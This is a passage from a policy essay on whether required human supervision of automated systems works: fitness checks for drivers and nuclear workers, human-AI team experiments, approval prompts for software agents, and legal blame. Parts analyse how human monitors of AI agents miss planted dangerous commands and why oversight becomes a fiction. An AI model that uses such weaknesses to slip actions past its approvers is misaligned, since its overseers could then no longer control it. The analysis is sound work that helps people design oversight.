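Planted errors also help people stay alert, since a reviewer who expects one every hour has a reason to keep reading. But baggage screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they have found the planted item or the system has told them there was none. Occasional tests with real objects help correct that.

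This method is hard to use with safety drivers on public roads, because nobody can responsibly make a car swerve at a cyclist to see whether the driver reacts. Companies can use a simulator or a closed course, but drivers will again know they are being tested.

### What nuclear plants ask of their staff

American nuclear plants combine several of these checks. Part 26 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules covers drugs, alcohol, tiredness and anything else that could impair a worker. Plants test staff for drugs and alcohol before giving them access, and again at random, after certain incidents and whenever someone suspects a problem.

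Plants currently conduct one random drug and alcohol test a year for every two workers. For alcohol, that is five times the recent minimum rate for airline staff. If every draw is independent, about 61 percent of workers go a year without a test. A worker who came in drunk on ten of 230 shifts would have about a 2 percent chance of a random test on one of those ten days. Random tests therefore deter people and find some habitual users, but they seldom catch a worker who is impaired on a particular day. A drug test can also detect use from days earlier, so a positive result doesn't prove that the person was impaired at work.

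Colleagues cover some of this gap. Plants train workers to watch for signs of impairment and report them, and must immediately take anyone who appears impaired off the job. People in a control room can therefore check on each other, much as two airline pilots do. This works less well for people who work alone or whose colleagues don't want to get them into trouble.

The rules generally limit people in the most safety-critical jobs to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period, 26 in any 48-hour period and 72 in any seven days, with at least ten hours off between shifts. Compliance is easy to check, but the limits guarantee only an opportunity to sleep, so a worker who spent the ten hours awake with a sick child would still comply.

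Some people try to cheat even under these rules. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to revise them, reports that 25 to 30 percent of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to defeat the test, usually by handing in synthetic urine or another person's. The proposal would let plants use saliva in every kind of test, because a collector can watch the person give the sample.

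Plants also test the laboratories by sending them samples of known content disguised as workers' samples, generally at least ten every quarter. These tests reveal unsatisfactory work every year. In some cases a laboratory has reported a sample as clean when it contained drugs.

The same proposal would halve the random testing rate for most of the plants' own employees, who test positive much less often than contractors. Reactor operators, security staff and contractors would stay at the present rate. Concentrating testing on reactor operators makes sense, since their mistakes could do the most harm. In 2025, 1,174 workers failed tests, the most in five years, according to *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). The total doesn't show whether drug use is increasing, because it doesn't account for how many people were tested.

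Two other proposed changes are relevant to remote supervision. One would let a doctor assess a worker's fitness by video if a trained person is in the room with the worker, partly because, as Pillsbury points out, the doctor can't smell alcohol over video. A separate proposal for very small reactors would let some operators design their own fitness programme if they could show, for example, that the reactor would keep radiation doses low after an accident without human help. This resembles the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 cars. At Level 4, the driver's sobriety no longer matters to safety because the car can handle its own failures.

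The small-reactor proposal also deals sensibly with false alarms. Plants could use gates that passively screen people for drugs or alcohol as they walk in. A positive result would generally lead to a proper test instead of a punishment.

### Who sees the results

A car can check its driver without reporting the result to anyone. The EU requires drowsiness and distraction systems to keep their data inside the car, withhold it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing. The American law's definition of impairment detection requires the car to limit driving and doesn't mention reporting the driver. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the problems it must resolve before it proposes a standard.

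Employers have a better claim to keep records, because they must be able to spot patterns and prove they acted on them. Uber recorded its safety drivers but rarely watched the footage, so the recording invaded their privacy without protecting anyone. A reasonable compromise is to keep short clips around each alert and delete the rest. An employer that tests reviewers with planted errors should decide in advance how it will use the scores, because reviewers who fear dismissal over a few unlucky misses will try to work out which items are planted.

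Some checks are harder on disabled people. A drooping eyelid may register as drowsiness on a camera, and a squint can cause errors in software that estimates gaze. The hand-held breath tester in the DADSS study needed a steady blow of at least eight seconds, which someone with lung disease may not manage, so a passive sensor would suit them better. A false alarm is also worse for a person who cannot walk to a bus stop. The car or employer should therefore offer another way to prove fitness, such as a different kind of test.

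Nuclear workers can obtain all the laboratory's records about their own sample and can ask a second laboratory to retest it. A driver who can't start the car because of a fitness check would need some equivalent that works within minutes.

None of these methods shows whether a person has the authority to act on what they notice. An inspector has to check that separately, for instance by trying the stop button.

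| Method | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or medical certificate | The person met a standard on the day of the examination | Drink, tiredness, new illness and faded skill |
| Breath test or interlock | The breath contained a certain amount of alcohol at that moment | Drugs, tiredness, later drinking and sometimes who blew |
| Passive alcohol sensor | The driver has probably been drinking | Drugs and tiredness; small differences around the limit |
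| Eyelid camera | The eyes have been closed for much of the last minute | Early drowsiness and many drunk people |
| Gaze camera | The person is looking in the right direction | Whether they understand what they see and will act |
| Random drug test | The person used a drug recently | Most bad days, and whether the person is impaired now |
| Observation by colleagues | Someone has noticed a change in behaviour | Subtle impairment and people who work alone |
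| Limit on hours | The employer left time for rest | Whether the person slept |
| Planted errors | How often the person catches errors of that kind | Unfamiliar errors, and those harder than the planted ones |

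## What the cases share, and when the requirement is a legal fiction

A person's fitness makes a difference only if the job gives them a chance to use it. Cigna's doctors refused claims in 1.2 seconds each, so giving the doctors a breath test would not have helped those patients. This table compares the eight kinds of supervision, using for each the arrangement with the clearest rules or the best evidence.

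| Person | Presence | Fitness condition | How anyone checks it | Time to act | Authority | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver of a Level 2 or 3 car | Driver's seat | Licence; alcohol limit | Police stops; cameras in some cars | Seconds at Level 2; about ten at Level 3 under UN rules | Full control | Driver; the manufacturer may share damages |
| Safety driver in a test car | Driver's seat | Clean driving record; training | Monitoring of the record | Two to four seconds in Tempe | Full control | In Tempe, the driver was convicted and Uber settled with the family |
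| Robotaxi monitor (Minneapolis proposal) | Within reach of the controls | Driving licence | Little beyond the licence | From almost none to minutes | Full control | Unclear |
| Airline pilot | Cockpit, with a second pilot | Licence, medical, alcohol limit, limit on hours | Examinations, random tests, the other pilot | Seconds to many minutes | Full control | Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible |
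| Remote assistant at Waymo | Remote desk | Driving licence, training, drug tests | Random tests, regular retraining | Several seconds or more if the car can wait | Advice that the software can reject | In California, the company receives notices of traffic violations |
| Insurer's doctor in California | Chain of approval | Medical licence, relevant competence | Licensing; surveys of the health plan | Usually up to five business days | Only a clinician can refuse on medical grounds | The health plan pays fines |
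| Doctor checking AI prescriptions in Utah | Chain of approval | Medical licence | Licensing | Before the prescription at first, afterwards in later stages | Can block early prescriptions | Mainly the company |
| Person approving a software agent's actions | At a computer | Usually none | Usually nothing | No limit, but often a few seconds in practice | Can refuse each action | Few specific rules; the firm for trading algorithms |

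Nearly everyone in the table can stop the machine or refuse its decision, so lack of authority is the least common weakness. The time they have to do so varies much more, from a few seconds on the road to a working week at an insurer.

The law also tends to hold individuals responsible when they sit at the controls, and companies when the person is further away. This makes some sense because a driver can do more than a remote adviser. But it means the people with the least time to act often take the blame.

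### A rough estimate of what the person adds

A supervisor reduces harm only if they prevent more of it than they cause. The net number of harms averted is roughly

*N* × *F* × *T* × *R* − *W*

*N* is the number of machine failures that would cause harm if nobody stepped in. *F* is the chance that the person is fit and paying attention, *T* is the chance that such a person notices the failure in time, and *R* is the chance that someone who has noticed does the right thing. *W* is the number of harms from wrong interventions, such as a driver swerving to avoid something the car was already handling safely.

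This table uses invented numbers, with 100 failures and six harmful interventions in each row.

| Situation | *F* | *T* | *R* | Failures averted | Net harms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24 | 18 |
| Slightly fitter people | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 26 | 20 |
| Much less time to notice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | About 5 | −1 |
| Much less time, but perfectly fit people | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

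Because the three chances are multiplied together, a very low one limits how much improving the others can help. When people have little time to notice a failure, even a perfect fitness check would avert only eight failures in 100. Before buying better breath testers, a regulator in that position should look for ways to give people more time.

Better software can also make a once-useful supervisor do more harm than good. If engineers cut the failures from 100 to 20, the supervisor would, under the starting assumptions, prevent only about five, fewer than the six harms they might still cause. Wrong interventions may also become rarer, but people may pay less attention.

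The formula treats the number of failures as fixed, although a company may take less care if it expects a person to catch its mistakes. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the safety driver. Suppose having someone on board led a company to accept 132 failures instead of 100. At the starting rates, the person would avert about 32, leaving about 100, which is no safer than having nobody on board.

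Regulators will rarely know the three chances separately, but they can measure the product of the three by planting errors. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their approval prompts, so *F* × *T* × *R* was about 0.14 for that task. The testers could take as long as they liked and only had to click "no", which suggests that attention was the main problem.

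### When the machine is better than the person

Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of how often wrong interventions outweigh right ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

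People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. For every 100 cases, then, people spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected in the first task, and corrected 17 more than they spoiled in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when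 to trust the software.

These experiments took place before mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from a much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers hand-checked only 30 papers at each stage.

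This is a serious problem for laws that require a person beside a machine. People do better with AI, which is a good reason to give doctors software, but it doesn't justify requiring a doctor beside software that is already more accurate alone. As AI improves, it will be more accurate alone at more tasks.

The experiments are less informative about drivers and pilots. In over 95 percent of the earlier systems, a person received the AI's advice and made every final decision, which resembles a radiologist's job more than a safety driver's. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, but a pilot who prevented one crash would be well worth having even if they made ordinary flights slightly less smooth.

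Dividing a task between people and AI may help. In the 2026 analysis, results tended to be better when each handled different parts, although other features of those experiments could explain this. The Swedish mammography trial divided the work in a similar way, using software to decide which images needed a second radiologist.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

Legislators often require human oversight without evidence that anyone can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because an agency can have someone approve whatever the software recommends.

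The documents that call for meaningful oversight generally specify a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green doubts that this is enough. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations can make them trust a bad recommendation more. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

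Green's second objection is that promising oversight makes a poor algorithm seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is only useful if it sometimes changes sentences, and then it needs to be accurate. Relying on the judge's discretion let the court avoid deciding whether COMPAS was accurate enough.

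This criticism fits approval prompts for software agents and Cigna's batch refusals very well, but is too sweeping for some of the other cases. Second pilots have a good record of recovering airliners when the other pilot collapses, and clinicians reviewing Medicare requests in Texas seem to have reversed many of the software's proposed refusals.

Michigan's unemployment agency is another counterexample. Its software accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds, often without human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an audit that found 93 percent of the automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed.

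The reviewers may have done a lot of good, even though an error rate of 44 percent is terrible. If 93 of every 100 accusations they saw were also false, and they kept all seven genuine ones, they must have thrown out about 87 of the false ones to reach that rate. This probably exaggerates the reviewers' effect, because the cases they saw may have been stronger to begin with. Even so, the state would have been wrong to respond to the remaining errors by removing the reviewers and keeping the software.

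Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it as proposed, and then win public approval. Utah did part of this by having outside clinicians review proposals for AI prescribing.

### Who absorbs the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls the person who takes the blame for an automated system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

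Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, stalling the aircraft. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

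The pilots did make serious errors, and they had more than four minutes to recover. But Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, under the certification rules, only the pilot can have failed. A standard for Level 3 cars that checked only whether the driver had ten seconds to take over would have the same weakness.

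Elish also cited the Tempe safety driver, before the full investigation had shown how long she spent looking away from the road. The captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* is a better example. In 2017 he switched an unreliable navigation system to manual, unaware that this removed safeguards. Steering control then passed between stations without the crew realising, partly because the notice on the screen was too small, and the ship hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences, according to Crootof and colleagues.

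Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that investigators had spent months on the cause before the story became public, and that the technicians could not see the fault. This is a good reason for prosecutors to wait for the technical investigation before charging an operator.

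Crootof and colleagues suggest that it is fair to hold a person responsible if they had the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes the compatible argument that failures are often outside the person's control, and that the law should assign responsibility according to how each system works. The test needs a qualification for drunk drivers, who lack judgement through their own choice. The man on the Bay Bridge could have decided not to drive his car, even though he could not have supervised it.

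### Reasons to keep a person who catches few errors

A rule requiring a human can be worthwhile even if the person rarely corrects the machine. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a human may fill: correcting errors, keeping the system running when the machine breaks down, explaining its decisions, showing respect for the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing things down, helping people use the system, preserving a job, or merely serving as proof that somebody has done something about the risk.

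Some of these roles require much less power than others. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it, and someone whose job the law wants to preserve only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues therefore recommend that legislators state which role they have in mind.

Accountability is a good reason to hold someone responsible, but that should be whoever controls the workload, often a manager or the company rather than the reviewer. Convicting one safety driver may deter others from picking up their phones, because they can choose not to, but it won't do much for someone whose attention drifts after two hours despite their best efforts. Penalties for the employer could encourage shorter shifts and regular checks.

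Delay can reduce harm even if the supervisor does nothing. If supervisors' wages keep a company's fleet at 100 cars instead of 1,000, there will be about 90 percent fewer failures. Crootof and colleagues mention a similar effect in finance, where requiring a person to approve each trade would slow high-frequency trading. But delay is harmful when the machine is safer than what it would replace, as Waymo's cars seem to be on city streets. A limit on the number of cars would cause the same delay without requiring companies to pay supervisors.

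The argument from respect is the hardest to measure. Someone refused medical care may reasonably want another person to have considered their case, even if software would have reached the same answer. Martin and Waldman, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI was more involved. But a doctor who signs a decision without opening the file doesn't show the patient respect.

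One bill can serve several purposes. California's SB 1246, as CalMatters summarises it, would require companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they might need at once, which could shorten the wait when many cars need help. The bill would also require remote drivers to be in the United States and have a licence valid in California. This would make it easier to hold them accountable but do little to make them more attentive.

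### Six signs of a legal fiction

When a rule is meant to catch errors, six signs suggest that people are meeting it only on paper. None of the eight cases clearly shows all six.

| Sign | Where it appears | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds on each refusal | A Waymo assistant can usually answer while the car waits |
| No information | Cigna's doctors saw no patient records | Radiologists in the Swedish trial read the mammograms themselves |
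| No authority | A doctor named on a later Utah prescription may never get a chance to stop it | Either airline pilot can take the controls |
| No check of fitness | Most people who approve a software agent's actions face no test | Airlines check their pilots' health, skills and sobriety |
| No record of refusals | Robotaxi companies keep secret how often remote staff intervene | Utah records how often doctors disagree with the AI |
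| Blame without control | The Navy charged the captain of the *John S. McCain* | California sends notices about driverless cars to the company |

Some signs matter more than others, so counting them is not a good way to judge a rule. A lack of time, information or authority can by itself make the person useless, however well they do everything else.

A supervisor may be fit even if nobody checks. In Tempe, an attentive safety driver could probably have stopped the car in time, so having one was a real safeguard that Uber failed to maintain. Closer monitoring of the driver might have fixed that problem, but monitoring Cigna's reviewers could not have fixed their reviews unless their workload was also much lower.

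Approval prompts are a harder case because the requirement looks sound when a person gets only a few prompts an hour, but not when they get 40. The same rule can therefore be effective in a quiet office and a fiction in a busy one, even with equally qualified people. An inspector should measure the workload as well as read the company's policy.

Refusal records also need careful interpretation. Some European guidance treats very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that the human is not really involved. But a target for disagreement would encourage reviewers to reject good decisions, and Green's evidence suggests that many overrides make outcomes worse. It is better to record which refusals were right and to test reviewers with planted errors.

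It is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control, even when the rule that does so prevents some accidents. But removing the blame, as Utah did for doctors who are only named on a prescription, does not give people back their control.

The Minneapolis ordinance shows why the purpose matters. It would have been only partly effective as a safety rule, because it did little to ensure that monitors paid attention. But it could have protected rideshare drivers' jobs even if the monitors never touched the controls.
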